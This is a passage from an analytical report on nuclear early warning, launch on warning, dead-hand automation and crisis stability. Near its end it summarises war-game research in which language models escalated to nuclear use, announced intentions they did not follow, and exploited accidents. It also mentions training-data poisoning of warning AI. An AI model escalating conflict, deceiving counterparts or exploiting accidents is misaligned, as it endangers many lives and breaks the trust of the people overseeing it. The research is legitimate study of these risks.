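Supervisors can also make things worse by stopping the machine when it is right. Let *e* be the share of the machine's reports that are wrong, *c* the share of those errors that people catch, and *f* the share of correct reports that people wrongly reject. *W* is the harm from acting on a wrong report, and *M* the harm from failing to act on a correct one. If we ignore the cost of the time it takes, supervision reduces the expected harm when:

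*e × c × W > (1 − e) × f × M*

Suppose 1% of the reports are wrong and people catch half of those errors. The table shows how often they could reject a correct report before they did more harm than good:

| Situation | Harm from a wrong action, compared with a wrong refusal | Highest tolerable rate of wrong refusals |
|---|---|---|
| A wrong shot only wastes an interceptor | One hundredth as bad | One in 20,000 |
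| The object may be an airliner | Ten times as bad | One in 20 |

No human crew is likely to meet the first standard, so there is a case for firing automatically at objects that are almost certainly missiles. A trained crew with good displays could realistically meet the second. The tolerable rate would be higher still for nuclear retaliation, because a wrong launch could start a war and surviving submarines can still answer a real attack.

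A high tolerance for wrong refusals helps only if people catch some of the errors. The Patriot crew that fired on the Tornado had a minute but no outside information. The Gettysburg's crew had it but didn't know that their own equipment was broken, and people who might have corrected them didn't speak up forcefully enough. The officials who stopped the boarding had time, separate evidence and the power to cancel. Petrov had at least a reason for doubt and a second set of sensors to consult. Without time, separate evidence, the power to cancel or a reason for doubt, a person's approval mostly creates a record of who was responsible.

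A supervisor who can do little to catch a machine's error at one moment can be useful a few minutes later. Before the radars can detect anything, a president told of a satellite detection can ask whether an attack makes political sense, but has no second sensor to check the report against. Waiting for the radar crews to finish lets the president catch an error that affects only the satellites, but it uses most of the time that Blair's timeline allows for deliberation.

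## Launch on warning and the other answers to a short warning time

Blair's timeline has a deadline because the president may want to fire the land-based missiles before incoming warheads reach them. A president prepared to lose those missiles could wait about ten more minutes and find out whether any warheads had exploded.

Missiles in silos can't move, and opponents know where they are, so a government may fear that a surprise attack would destroy most of its silos. It may also fear decapitation, an attack that kills its leaders or cuts them off from their forces. Launching on warning lets leaders give the order while they still can, and gets the missiles out before the incoming warheads arrive. The launched missiles don't intercept those warheads, so they don't protect anyone from them.

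The American name for the policy is "launch under attack". *Prove It Before You Use It* (Falcone, Cefalu and colleagues, 2023) traces it to 1979, when planners feared that Soviet missiles could destroy the Minuteman force and its command posts. The planners allowed at least five minutes for the launch, which left at most 25 minutes for everything before it.

### What an early launch would save

The United States has about 400 Minuteman missiles, each with one warhead. Suppose an attacker sends *n* warheads at every silo, and each has an independent chance *k* of destroying it:

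*missiles that survive = 400 × (1 − k)^n*

| Chance that one warhead destroys a silo | Survivors if the attacker sends one per silo | Survivors if the attacker sends two per silo |
|---|---|---|
| 80% | 80 | 16 |
| 50% | 200 | 100 |
| 30% | 280 | 196 |

Falcone and colleagues cite simulations by researchers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology in which hundreds of Minuteman missiles survive a first strike. By this rough formula, that many would survive only if the warheads were fairly unreliable or the attacker sent only one at each silo. Sending two at each would use 800 warheads, nearly half of those Russia has deployed on its long-range forces. It's therefore no longer safe to assume that the silos would be destroyed, though they still might be.

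Submarines at sea carry hundreds more warheads, which an attacker can't destroy without finding the submarines. Falcone and colleagues also cite an analysis in which the United States has more warheads per target after a Russian strike than before it, because many Russian silos would be empty and not worth hitting. An early launch would therefore save part of an already large US force, but it might save nearly the whole force of a country with a few fixed silos and no submarines.

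### How a false alarm could become a war

A country that waits for impact before retaliating finds out that an alarm was false when the half-hour flight time passes and nothing explodes. If it launches on a false warning, it cannot recall its missiles, and the other country's sensors will detect a real attack, which could lead that country to launch as well.

Let *p* be the chance that the reported attack is real, *G* the benefit of saving the silo missiles from a real attack, and *C* the harm of launching at a country that hasn't attacked. Launching on warning does less expected harm than waiting only if:

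*p > C/(C + G)*

If starting a nuclear war by mistake is 100 times worse than losing the silos, *p* has to be above 99%. In the earlier example of two sensors that rarely share an error, a confirmed alarm was real about 50% of the time in a quiet period and 99% of the time in a severe crisis. Such an alarm would barely reach the threshold in a severe crisis and would fall well short of it in a quiet period.

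Supporters can fairly object that this leaves out deterrence. An attacker who expects to hit empty silos has less reason to attack, and the United States gets that benefit without firing anything. That is a reason to have the ability to launch on warning, but it gives a president little reason to use it when an alarm comes.

### Having the option and relying on it

A state relies on launch on warning if it couldn't retaliate adequately after absorbing an attack. If it could, launch on warning is only an option, and the state can let the deadline for launching pass.

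American governments have long claimed to be in the latter position. In 1981 President Reagan directed the armed forces "not to rely on launching our nuclear forces in an irrevocable manner" after a report of a Soviet attack, although bombers, which can turn back, had to be ready to take off. In 1997 Robert Bell, a National Security Council official, said that American policy was to wait until detonations confirmed an attack before retaliating. He acknowledged that the United States had the technical ability to launch sooner.

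Falcone and colleagues don't find this very reassuring. They argue that the option alone puts a "premium on haste in a crisis", because letting the deadline pass is also a decision, and the president may face its consequences. They don't cite a case in which this happened, but Blair's schedule gives their argument some support. Officers hurry to find the president by minute 9 and finish the briefing by minute 10 only because somebody might want to launch by minute 27.

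Russia's position is less clear. Under its published nuclear doctrine, Russia could use nuclear weapons if it received reliable information about a ballistic missile launch against itself or its allies. In 2018 President Putin described a plan to respond once the warning system had confirmed that missiles were heading for Russian territory. Russian officers have separate terms for a strike launched while enemy missiles are in flight and one launched after they land, so they have clearly planned for both.

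Podvig's view that the Soviet Union would have waited for explosions before launching is consistent with this, because a doctrine can permit launch on warning without requiring it, and leaders may be much more cautious than their doctrine. But his argument is mainly about Soviet procedures. Russia has since launched new infrared satellites and built new warning radars, which make launching on warning more practical than it was in 1983. Blair's worry about what frightened leaders would do applies to both periods. It's unclear from the public evidence whether Russia would wait today.

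### China's early warning counterstrike

China is building a similar capability, which it calls early warning counterstrike. The Pentagon assessed in December 2025 that China uses large radars and infrared satellites to detect incoming missiles and could launch its own before they explode. China has promised never to use nuclear weapons first, and its military texts have treated launching on warning as compatible with that promise. But if China launched on a false warning, it would be using nuclear weapons first by mistake.

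Chinese experts worry about false alarms, according to *Experts Indicate Evolving Safeguards for Early Warning Counterstrike Posture* (Richter and Tom, 2026), written for the Jamestown Foundation, an American research institute. One expert, writing in the Chinese armed forces' newspaper, cited the false alarms of 1980 and 1983 as a reason not to automate retaliation. Zhou Bo, a retired senior colonel, has warned that false alarms will become more likely if all the major powers raise their nuclear readiness.

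These experts mostly propose technical remedies. One team suggests combining several radar scans and accepting only detections near the predicted path, much like the track test described earlier. Researchers at the Air Force Early Warning Academy have studied what causes false alarms in infrared satellites and how to suppress them. Several analysts expect AI to improve the data, help distinguish real alarms from false ones and give leaders more time. Richter and Tom found few proposals for political or procedural safeguards, such as requiring leaders to wait for a second source.

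Richter and Tom infer that China probably wants to reduce false alarms without slowing its response. They mention a 2018 study of 904 Chinese-language technical writings on AI, in which the writers worried mostly about missed attacks. They also report that a senior researcher at a Rocket Force academy received praise for removing security measures that slowed command.

Richter and Tom are most concerned that Chinese engineers want to merge data from different sensors into one assessment, which could hide a disagreement between satellites and radar. They would be less worried if the merged assessment were only advisory, or if a separate algorithm analyzed the data from each kind of sensor. They think China probably lacks a robust requirement for two sources and is unlikely to automate retaliation.

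This is useful evidence about what Chinese engineers are working on, but weaker evidence about launch procedures. Technical journals publish technical solutions, and a government would probably keep its rules for authorising a nuclear strike secret. Richter and Tom acknowledge that nobody can assess those rules with high confidence. They also read Chinese work on detecting cruise missiles and stealth aircraft as preparation for interception, not retaliation, so improvements in detection speed aren't always a sign that China could launch a counterstrike sooner.

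### India and Pakistan

Neighbours have much less time. For a short-range missile on its most efficient path, ignoring air resistance and the curve of the Earth, the flight time is roughly:

*time = √(2 × distance/g)*

where *g* is the acceleration due to gravity, 9.8 metres per second squared. Islamabad and Delhi are about 680 km apart, which gives 373 seconds, or a little over six minutes. On the American schedule, officers would still be trying to reach the president when the warhead landed. RTVI, a Russian-language news outlet, quotes the political scientist Nathan Orlando as saying that hypersonic weapons and radar evasion could reduce the time for nuclear decisions to three minutes.

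Although a missile can cross between India and Pakistan in minutes, India says it will retaliate only after an attack. Both countries have traditionally kept warheads separate from missiles in peacetime, though India seems to be moving some to higher readiness. In March 2022 India accidentally fired an unarmed cruise missile that landed in Pakistan. Pakistan tracked it, had only minutes to interpret it, and chose to wait rather than fire back, though a single missile during a quiet period is less alarming than a report of a nuclear attack.

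Pakistan has not ruled out using nuclear weapons first, and keeping warheads in storage becomes harder as both countries acquire submarines and ready-to-fire missiles. If either country decided it had to launch before impact, it would have almost no time for a human decision.

### The case for automating retaliation

In *America Needs a “Dead Hand”*, Lowther and McGiffin (2019) propose an AI-based system that would detect an attack and order a response the president chose beforehand. They think hypersonic and stealthy weapons are shrinking the president's time to decide to at most six minutes. An opponent might then believe it could destroy the American leadership and command system before anyone gave an order, but it would have nothing to gain by attacking if retaliation were certain.

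*America Needs a Dead Hand More than Ever*, published in War on the Rocks, later refined the design. A new president would work through possible attacks with advisers in peacetime and choose a response to each. In manual mode, software would process warnings faster and show the president the response already chosen for the most similar attack. A president might switch on automatic mode during a crisis, after telling the opponent. The system would then match the attack to a stored response and authorise it. Several algorithms of different designs would have to agree at each step, and people would step in if the algorithms disagreed.

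This addresses a weakness in the current arrangement. Lowther and McGiffin point out that presidents don't take part in the nuclear command exercises, so a president might face the decision for the first time during an attack. A choice made calmly over several days could well be better than one made in seven minutes. The manual mode would keep much of this advantage without letting a machine launch weapons.

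Their time figures are less convincing. The six minutes come from a RAND engineer's remark about hypersonic cruise missiles. At five times the speed of sound, such a missile travels roughly 540 km in six minutes, so the launcher would have to be fairly close to its target. Hypersonic gliders launched from intercontinental rockets take about as long as other missiles to cross the world, and infrared satellites can detect the rocket. Because the glider flies lower, ground radar may detect it later, leaving less time for confirmation. The case for automation is therefore strongest for a sudden attack on Washington from nearby, which wouldn't destroy the submarines.

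### Perimeter and its human operator

The Soviet Union built Perimeter, the best-known dead hand, in the 1980s. Schwartz and Horowitz (2025) describe how it worked in *Out of the Loop*. Once someone had switched it on, the system used radiation, seismic and air-pressure sensors to look for a nuclear explosion on Soviet territory. If it found one, it checked whether it could still communicate with the leadership. If it couldn't, it passed the authority to launch to a lower-ranking official in a protected bunker. According to Lowther and McGiffin, special missiles would then transmit launch codes to the remaining forces.

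This makes Perimeter less automatic than its reputation, at least if the official could refuse. The Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists' *Strangelove redux* (2019) calls it semi-automated. Other accounts omit the official. In Reader Supported News' *Never Give Artificial Intelligence the Nuclear Codes*, for example, flashes and a surge in radioactivity lead straight to a launch. The same article quotes a Russian commander's 2011 statement that the system was on "combat duty" and a former commander's 2018 claim that it had "even been improved". It is unclear from either quotation whether an official still has to act. War on the Rocks mentions, but does not endorse, media reports that Perimeter now uses AI.

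Lowther and McGiffin think an American dead hand would serve a similar purpose. But the automatic mode they describe has a very different trigger:

| | Perimeter, as Schwartz and Horowitz describe it | Lowther and McGiffin's automatic mode |
|---|---|---|
| Trigger | A nuclear explosion and loss of contact with leaders | Detection of incoming weapons |
| Who or what then authorises the launch | An official in a bunker | Software, using the president's earlier choice |
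| Effect of a false missile warning | None by itself | Possibly a nuclear launch |

Perimeter could give a leader more time, because a leader who knew that retaliation would follow even after their death had less reason to launch on an uncertain warning. Lowther and McGiffin suggest that this was one of its purposes. Their American version would automate launch on warning, which would keep the early deadline and remove the person who might notice a mistake.

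Using the automatic mode only in a crisis would limit the exposure, but perhaps not enough. With the original figures from the event tree for accidental launch, but nobody to catch errors, two weeks in automatic mode would carry this risk:

*0.1 × 0.001 × 14/365 ≈ 0.000004, or about one in 260,000*

That is nearly four times the risk of a whole year with people involved. Requiring several algorithms to agree would reduce the risk, as long as they made different mistakes. If each of three algorithms accepted one false report in 100, independently of the others, all three would accept one in a million. If a tenth of each algorithm's errors had a cause common to all three, all three would accept about one in 1,000.

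### Do people believe automated threats more?

Schwartz and Horowitz tested a different argument for automation, that it may lead an opponent to take a threat more seriously. A threat against a country that can retaliate with nuclear weapons is hard to believe, because carrying it out would be suicidal. A leader who hands the decision to a machine gives up the chance to back down, like a driver in a game of chicken who throws away the steering wheel.

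All three experiments were set in a fictional 2030 in which Russia has invaded Estonia. Participants first read a vague warning from Putin that NATO should not use missiles or strike aircraft against Russian forces there. They then read an explicit threat to launch at least one nuclear weapon at Britain and other European countries if NATO did so. In one version Putin kept control of the launch decision, and in the other an AI system would launch automatically. Participants estimated the chance of nuclear use and said whether they would support military action despite the threat.

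The first experiment, in September 2023, involved 800 members of the British public. The second, in February 2024, involved about 1,060. It was a harder test because the researchers removed a sentence saying that a computer, not Putin, would make the final decision. The third, in October 2024, involved 117 members of the British parliament, who read both explicit threats in random order.

| Automated threat compared with a human-controlled one | Public, first experiment | Public, second experiment | Members of parliament |
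|---|---|---|---|
| Estimated chance that Russia would carry it out | 12.3 points higher | Higher | No clear difference (39.1% against 38.5%) |
| Willingness to back down | Higher | No clear difference | About 9 points higher |
| Estimated chance of accidental use | Over 13 points higher | Higher | No clear difference (28.2% against 26.3%) |

In the first experiment, making the threat explicit also raised the share of the public who thought nuclear use was more likely than not, from 35% after a vague warning to 56%. It lowered support for using missiles or strike aircraft from 54% to 45%. But explicit threats also made people more hostile to Russia and more willing to increase military spending, which could later harm the country that made them.

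The politicians' answers are puzzling, because automation made them more willing to back down without making them think an attack was more likely. Schwartz and Horowitz suggest that they may have been less sure of their estimates, or may have found it easier to justify backing down from a machine. Both explanations are plausible, but 9 points in a group of 117 is only ten or eleven people, and the result should be replicated before anyone bases nuclear policy on it.

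The experiments also gave automation an advantage that a real government might not have. Participants read that British and American intelligence agencies had confirmed the system was switched on. Schwartz and Horowitz (2026) admit in *Putting Armageddon on Autopilot* that a state would be unlikely to share its source code in practice, and that opponents might suspect a bluff. They call the effects "meaningful but modest" and urge NATO countries not to automate their own launches.

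The experiments also do not test the kind of threat that Lowther and McGiffin have in mind. The Russian threat in the story is meant to protect a conquest, and people have good reason to doubt it. A threat to retaliate after a massive nuclear attack is already much easier to believe, so automating it may add less credibility.

### Replies to the dead hand

Orlando's reply, *Salvific User Error*, appeared in the April–May 2026 issue of *Survival*. According to RTVI, he accepts that certainty is the main attraction of a dead hand, but argues that deterrence also depends on time, communication and the ability to reconsider, which humans contribute. He thinks doubt, fear and caution have kept deterrence stable, even though they may look like defects in a system meant to guarantee retaliation.

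Petrov is one of Orlando's main examples. Orlando believes that Petrov's superiors would almost certainly have ordered a launch if he had reported the alarm, the claim Podvig disputes. The example still supports the narrower point that a person can use a reason nobody programmed in advance. Orlando also cites research in which language models escalated war games, sometimes to nuclear use. This research is less relevant to Lowther and McGiffin's design, in which the president, rather than a language model, chooses the responses.

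He concedes that potential attackers may suspect that retaliation would be automatic, since nobody can guarantee that every country will obey a ban on AI launch decisions, and that this suspicion could deter them. If suspicion is enough, a state can get much of the deterrent benefit without building an automatic launch system. It would avoid the risk of malfunction but, as Schwartz and Horowitz point out, it would also have a reason to bluff.

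They add that hackers might trigger or disable an automated system, and that one based on opaque machine learning would be riskier than rule-based equipment like Perimeter. War on the Rocks describes the general problem as a balance between positive control, which ensures that weapons fire when the proper authority orders it, and negative control, which prevents them from firing otherwise. A dead hand strengthens positive control by removing one of the negative controls, the person who can decline to launch.

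### Ways to give leaders more time

The most direct remedy for a short warning time is a force that can survive an attack. Submarines at sea and missiles on trucks or trains don't need to launch before warheads arrive, because the attacker doesn't know exactly where to aim. In *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability*, Horowitz (2026) expects states to take fewer risks with AI if they trust their ability to strike back.

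Such forces are expensive, and Lowther and McGiffin note that making American land-based missiles mobile would require a radical change to a modernisation plan already expected to cost $494 billion over a decade. Better sensors may also make the forces harder to hide, and ChinaTalk's discussion raises the possibility that AI could one day help detect submarines throughout the oceans. Surviving missiles are useful only if someone with the authority to order their launch also survives and can reach the crews.

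A state with survivable forces can then wait for impact. Explosions are strong evidence that a warning is real, since sensor faults and software errors don't produce them. Lowther and McGiffin object that waiting means accepting the deaths of many Americans in a first strike. But retaliation wouldn't stop the missiles already in flight, so launching early would save few of those people, though it might save some from a later wave by destroying weapons the enemy had held back. Their stronger objection is that the attack might kill the president and damage the command system too badly for it to organise a response.

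Putting missiles on lower alert means they physically take longer to launch. Crews could store warheads away from missiles, for example, or remove a part that takes hours to refit. A false alarm that lasts ten minutes then can't cause a launch, even if everyone believes it. In a crisis, though, both sides might hurry to restore their missiles, and each could mistake the other's work for preparations to attack. The side that finished first would briefly have an advantage. It would also be difficult to verify that missiles on a submarine are on lower alert.

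The fourth idea is to decide now and launch later. Falcone and colleagues take it from James Winnefeld, a retired admiral who once commanded NORAD, and call it "decide-under-attack". After a warning, the president could order a delayed strike and cancel it if the warning proves false. If the president died or lost contact, the order would stand. This gives some of Perimeter's assurance of retaliation while leaving the original decision with the president.

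The scheme protects the president's authority better than it protects the silos, because missiles that wait until after impact may no longer exist. It also changes what happens when communications fail. Normally no message means no launch, but a delayed order goes ahead unless somebody stops it. Falcone and colleagues recognise that an enemy could fake an attack convincingly, prompt the order and then block the cancellation. They expect other communication channels to survive, since no warheads would have landed. The risk is:

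*accidental launches = false alarms that prompt a delayed order × chance that the cancellation fails*

Presidents might give a delayed order more readily because they could cancel it. If they gave delayed orders after ten times as many false alarms as they would immediate ones, cancellation would have to work more than nine times in ten for the policy to be safer than an immediate launch. Requiring confirmed explosions before the order took effect would remove most of the danger of a mistaken launch.

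### Who sets the deadline

On Blair's timeline, the policies compare like this:

| Policy | Latest time for the president's order | What people know before missiles leave |
|---|---|---|
| Launch on warning | About minute 20 | Satellite reports, and radar reports if the president waits |
| Decide now, launch later | Just before impact, at about minute 27 | Whether warheads have exploded, if the delay is long enough |
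| Wait for impact | Hours or days later, if someone with authority survives | Whether warheads have exploded, and where |
| Lower alert | Hours or more after the warning | The same, because crews first have to restore the missiles |

The incoming missile takes the same half hour to arrive in every row, so for the United States, doctrine sets the deadline much more than technology does. Technology determines how much a state loses by waiting. A country with a few vulnerable silos may lose most of its ability to retaliate, so it has a much better excuse for acting quickly than a country with submarines at sea.

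AI may not give leaders more time to think, even if it speeds up warning. In Texas National Security Review's *Challenges and Opportunities for AI in Military Systems* (2026), a speaker describes the hopeful argument that faster warning gives leaders more time and that people with more time choose better, but thinks more experts hold the opposite view. In *AI doesn't need 'superintelligence' or evil intent to start a nuclear war*, Slovic and Lin (2026) warn that AI could speed up escalation and overwhelm leaders with information. Two extra minutes of warning wouldn't give a president more time to think if they came with three extra minutes of reading.

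Faster assessment can also make an earlier launch deadline possible. An attacker might use submarine missiles, which would arrive well before the main attack, to explode warheads high above the silos and keep American missiles from launching safely. Planners have no reason to demand a launch before those explosions if crews can't finish their assessment in time, but some would want one if software could.

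China's research suggests that this concern is realistic. The analysts Richter and Tom describe hope AI will add decision time, but their force values speed, and they want fewer false alarms without a slower response. Such a force will probably use at least some of the saved minutes to launch earlier. In the United States, the president could get those minutes, but only if the procedures keep the launch deadline where it is. Deciding to wait for impact would require no new software and would give the president far more time than any plausible software improvement.

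## Whether two automated defences facing each other stay stable

Any crisis involves at least two warning systems, and each side watches what the other does. Here, two opposing systems are stable if a false or minor signal dies out instead of growing as each side responds to the other.

Two defences that only intercept should be stable. A Phalanx gun fires only at objects flying towards its ship, so two rival ships could sit near each other for days without setting off each other's guns. The danger begins when one side's response gives the other something new to respond to, such as a higher state of alert, a shot at the launcher, or an interceptor that looks like an attacking missile.

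Horowitz and colleagues distinguish accidental from inadvertent escalation. In accidental escalation, a state does something it never intended, perhaps because equipment failed. In inadvertent escalation, it acts deliberately without realising that it has crossed the other side's red line. Better engineering can reduce accidents, but it does little to stop a state from crossing a red line it doesn't know about.

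### A simple model of two sides reacting

The numbers in this model are only an illustration. Side A raises its alert by *a* times B's last move, and side B raises its alert by *b* times A's. If A starts with a move of size 1, perhaps because of a false alarm, B answers with *b* and A then answers with *ab*. After *n* full exchanges:

*size of A's move = (ab)^n*

The moves grow if *ab* is above 1 and fade if it is below 1.

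| *a* | *b* | *ab* | A's move after 5 exchanges | A's move after 10 exchanges |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.64 | 0.11 | 0.01 |
| 1.5 | 0.6 | 0.90 | 0.59 | 0.35 |
| 1.5 | 0.8 | 1.20 | 2.5 | 6.2 |
| 1.2 | 1.2 | 1.44 | 6.2 | 38 |

In the second row, A overreacts by 50% every time, but the crisis still fades because B underreacts enough to offset it. In the last row, the crisis grows even though each side overreacts by only 20%.

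A pause for human review slows escalation but does not stop it if the reviewers approve whatever response the software recommends. With *a* and *b* both at 1.2, A's move grows to more than ten times its original size after seven exchanges. That takes seven seconds if machines complete an exchange every second, and 70 minutes if people take ten minutes over each one.

A person can stop the growth by declining to match the other side. If A's commander halves every recommended response, *a* falls from 1.2 to 0.6, *ab* falls to 0.72, and the moves shrink over successive rounds. One side can do this alone, but it has to bring *a* below 1/*b*, so it needs more restraint against an opponent that reacts more strongly.

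The pause is still useful if people use it to find out what happened. If a false alarm takes ten minutes to expose, two sides acting at human speed will have completed one exchange by then. Machines could have completed 600 in the same time and reached their highest alert long before the false alarm was exposed.

Restraint also has to be recognisable to the other side. Burgess Laird's *The Risks of Autonomous Weapons Systems for Crisis Stability and Conflict Escalation* (RAND, 2020) warns that weapons programmed to exploit every tactical opportunity might treat a lull as a chance to attack, or a show of resolve as preparation for an imminent strike. The model excludes such misreadings because, in it, a smaller move always draws a smaller reply.

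Nobody has measured *a* or *b* for real forces. Horowitz and colleagues observe that accidents have often raised tension between countries without leading to escalation, which suggests that the product of *a* and *b* has usually been below 1. But people made most of those decisions, so the record is weaker evidence about two automated systems.

### Wargames with autonomous weapons

RAND explored the problem in a wargame for its 2020 report *Deterrence in the Age of Thinking Machines*. It was set in a future where China dominated its region, the United States, Japan and South Korea were trying to balance against it, and everyone had autonomous weapons. Yuna Wong, the report's lead author, describes the game in RAND's *The Serious Side of Gaming* (2020). The conflict escalated until people died, though her team had wondered whether robots might destroy each other without anyone caring much.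 After the first deaths, she says, "it was a different game". In her account, the machines escalated in ways that people didn't expect and couldn't manage.

Players also signalled resolve by changing how much autonomy their systems had. In the model, B will notice a switch to automatic, and the switch can also raise *a* for every later exchange. A government that switched to look firm could therefore make the situation less stable even if its opponent understood the signal as intended.

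RAND calls the work exploratory, and it covered conventional conflict, not nuclear warning. The weapons were imaginary, so their reactions presumably reflected what the designers and players expected of them. The game is good evidence that this kind of escalation is conceivable and that experienced people may not anticipate it, but it can't show how often it would happen.

*Algorithmic Stability*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), reports a more controlled experiment, a set of crisis simulations in early 2023 that randomly varied what players knew about a rival's use of AI. The level of AI had no observable effect on the players' strategy, and they generally tried to combine several instruments of power, such as diplomacy and economic pressure. The experiment tested whether people plan differently against a rival with more AI. It doesn't contradict RAND's finding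 about speed, because a player can choose a sensible strategy and still lose control of the machines carrying it out.

CNAS, a Washington research institute, says that Chinese writers call fighting too fast for human control a battlefield "singularity", while some Americans call it "hyperwar" (CNAS, 2021). It adds that in such fighting people might find it hard to limit or end a war.

### The stock market crash of 2010

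Financial markets are a real example of automated systems reacting to one another. On 6 May 2010, the Dow Jones share index fell by about 1,000 points, or 9%, and recovered most of the loss within minutes.

In a joint report that September, the two American market regulators traced the crash largely to one investment firm's program for selling 75,000 futures contracts on the S&P 500 index, worth about $4.1 billion. The program aimed to sell 9% of the volume traded in the previous minute, whatever the price. High-frequency traders bought many of the contracts and quickly sold them to each other. At one point they traded 27,000 contracts in 14 seconds while adding only about 200 to their holdings. This raised the trading volume, so the program sold faster. Each system was following its own rules, and the feedback between them did not require a malfunction.

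Some later research questioned how much the selling program was to blame. In 2016, a London trader pleaded guilty to placing fake orders, including on the day of the crash, though people still dispute how much those orders contributed. If they did contribute, a deliberate false signal helped start the fall.

The futures exchange's software then paused trading for five seconds, and prices steadied and began to rise. A pause merely slows things down when the reactions after it are the same as those before, but here buyers used the five seconds to reconsider and came back. Regulators soon introduced five-minute halts for individual shares that moved by 10% within five minutes.

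Nazir and Imtiaz (2026), in *The Algorithm and the Bomb*, describe a similar idea for nuclear command systems, a "default-to-delay" design in which strange inputs make the system slow down instead of speeding up its alerts. This would give people time to investigate a false alarm, but an attacker who knew about the design might send strange inputs to delay the defender.

The larger difference is that an exchange can stop all traders at once, while no authority can order two hostile armed forces to pause together. A country that pauses alone may fear losing its missiles. Exchanges also cancelled more than 20,000 trades made at absurd prices in 2010, but nobody can undo a missile strike. Even in markets, halts don't always help. On 24 August 2015 the newer rules triggered nearly 1,300 halts, and traders struggled to price funds whose underlying shares weren't trading.

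### Language models as nuclear leaders

In *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne (2026) had language models play the leaders of two fictional nuclear powers. GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash each played six games against each of the others and one against a copy of itself, 21 games in all. Every turn, both players secretly chose one of 30 actions, from complete surrender to full nuclear war. They also announced an intention, which they didn't have to follow.

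Tactical nuclear weapons were used in 95% of the games, and 76% escalated to strategic nuclear threats. After one side made a nuclear move, which could be as little as announcing that it was considering nuclear weapons, its opponent de-escalated only 25% of the time. No model chose any of the eight options for making concessions.

Payne also included accidents, which come closest to a test of stability as defined here. When a player chose a nuclear-level action, there was a 5% to 15% chance that the game would replace it with an action one to three steps more severe. Only the player whose action was replaced knew it was an accident. Accidents happened in 86% of games, and models sometimes tried to exploit them. After one accident, GPT-5.2 reasoned that its opponent might now think it unpredictable and that it could use this. In two of the tournament's three full-scale nuclear attacks, GPT-5.2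 had chosen a less severe action and an accident escalated it.

The rules gave the models good reason to escalate. The player who chose the more severe action generally gained territory in proportion to the gap, so matching the opponent gained nothing and holding back lost ground. A lead of five points won the game. The game therefore rewarded players for keeping *a* above 1. Even so, when GPT-5.2 played itself in a dispute over alliances, neither side went beyond nuclear signalling in 40 turns, although one was slowly losing territory.

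Deadlines seemed to matter a lot. GPT-5.2's median peak escalation was 175 in games without a deadline and 900 in games with one, on a scale where 1,000 is full nuclear war. But the deadline games also used different scenarios, one of which told the players that whoever struck first would probably survive. Payne acknowledges that he can't fully separate the effect of the deadline from that of the scenario.

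Researchers disagree about why AI models escalate in war games. Panda and Reddie (2026), in *I'm Sorry, Dave. I'm Afraid I Can't De-escalate*, suspect the training text, because published work on nuclear strategy contains much more about threats than about ending a crisis. League and Dawson (2026), in *Where Does AI Escalation Come From?*, suspect the design of the games. They simulated a crisis in which the models set their own goals and described their moves freely. The models avoided war, even after one side received new tactical nuclear weapons, but they used nuclear weapons when League and Dawson told that side to settle the dispute on its own terms.

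League and Dawson ran each version only a few times and don't claim to have settled the matter. They propose a few hundred runs with a single model, changing the goals and the form of the moves separately. Until someone does this, it's hard to justify Nazir and Imtiaz's claim that Payne's research "proved" AI systems ignore the taboo on nuclear use.

*Human vs. Machine* (Lamparth, Corso, Ganz and colleagues, 2024) compared how 107 national security experts and language models responded to a fictional US–Chinese crisis. In Payne's summary, the models were significantly more aggressive and very sensitive to how the scenario was framed.

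All of these experiments put language models in the place of leaders or their advisers. A warning system has the narrower job of establishing whether something has been launched and where it is going, and it doesn't bargain or bluff. Payne's results are therefore weak evidence about a detector that only reports tracks, but they would matter for missile warning if a language model also advised a president on how to respond.

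### Defensive steps that look like preparation to attack

Each side has to guess what the other's moves mean, and several sensible precautions have an alarming second reading:

| Step | Defensive purpose | What the other side may fear |
|---|---|---|
| Dispersal: moving missiles out of their bases, sending bombers to other airfields or submarines to sea | Making the forces harder to destroy | The forces are getting ready to fire |
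| Launching interceptors | Stopping an incoming missile | The rockets are themselves an attack |
| "Left of launch" operations: using hacking, jamming or strikes to stop missiles before they leave the ground | Preventing an attack that seems imminent | The start of a disarming strike |

Mobile forces let a leader wait for impact before responding, but dispersing them can frighten the opponent. A government can reduce this problem by keeping some of them dispersed all the time, so that fewer have to move suddenly in a crisis.

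Interceptors launched from Alaska at North Korean missiles might have to fly roughly towards the Russian Far East, and a Russian satellite would detect a large rocket rising from American territory. A person who approved the launch might have a moment to warn Moscow, but an automatic launch would leave time only for an automatic message, which Russian officers might not believe.

Left-of-launch operations are the hardest to justify as purely defensive, because they attack another country's forces before it has fired. They also create a new source of false signals, since a country that expects its opponent to sabotage its missiles may mistake an ordinary computer failure for the start of an attack.

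Laird describes a similar problem with conventional strikes. In his scenario, set around 2030, NATO sends swarms of autonomous weapons against air defences and command posts in Kaliningrad, Russian territory on the Baltic, to help drive out an invasion force. Russia's nuclear forces rely on some of the same networks. Moscow might conclude that NATO was trying to disarm it and consider using nuclear weapons while it still could.

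Golden Dome, the planned American missile shield, raises this fear on a larger scale. In a joint statement in May 2025, China and Russia called it "deeply destabilizing" and objected to its plans for defeating missiles before launch. Their main argument is that a shield does much more for a country that strikes first. Suppose a rival has 400 warheads and the shield can stop 100. If the rival attacks first, 300 get through. If the United States attacks first and destroys 80% of them, only 80 remain, and the shield could stop them all. The shield creates this advantage even if its builders don't plan to strike first.

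China and Russia have an interest in making an American programme sound aggressive, and both are developing missile defences of their own. Stability, however, depends more on whether they believe their claims than on whether those claims are true. Horowitz and colleagues similarly argue that a state may rely more heavily on nuclear weapons if it thinks its opponent's AI can find its mobile missiles or submarines, whether or not the technology works.

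### How better warning could calm a crisis

The case for more automation is that many crises grow because people don't know what is happening. Horowitz and colleagues think automation, used properly, could reduce accidents and give leaders more time. In the model, better warning would reduce false first moves. It could also lower *a* by showing that a troubling movement was only an exercise.

History gives this argument real support, since satellites and radars that showed no attack ended the American false alarms of 1979 and 1980.

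How much the absence of a warning should reassure a leader depends on how often the system misses attacks. Suppose a leader thinks there is a 10% chance that an attack has begun, but the warning system reports nothing. If the system would detect 80% of attacks, the chance falls to about 2%. If it would detect 99%, the chance falls to about 0.1%, which is a much better reason to wait. The leader also has to trust that nobody has tampered with the system. RAND's *How Might Artificial Intelligence Affect the Risk of Nuclear War?* (Geist and Lohn, 2018) reports that many experts worried about an adversary subverting even a very capable AI by hacking it, poisoning its training data or manipulating its inputs. An attacker could use those methods to keep the system from reporting a real attack.

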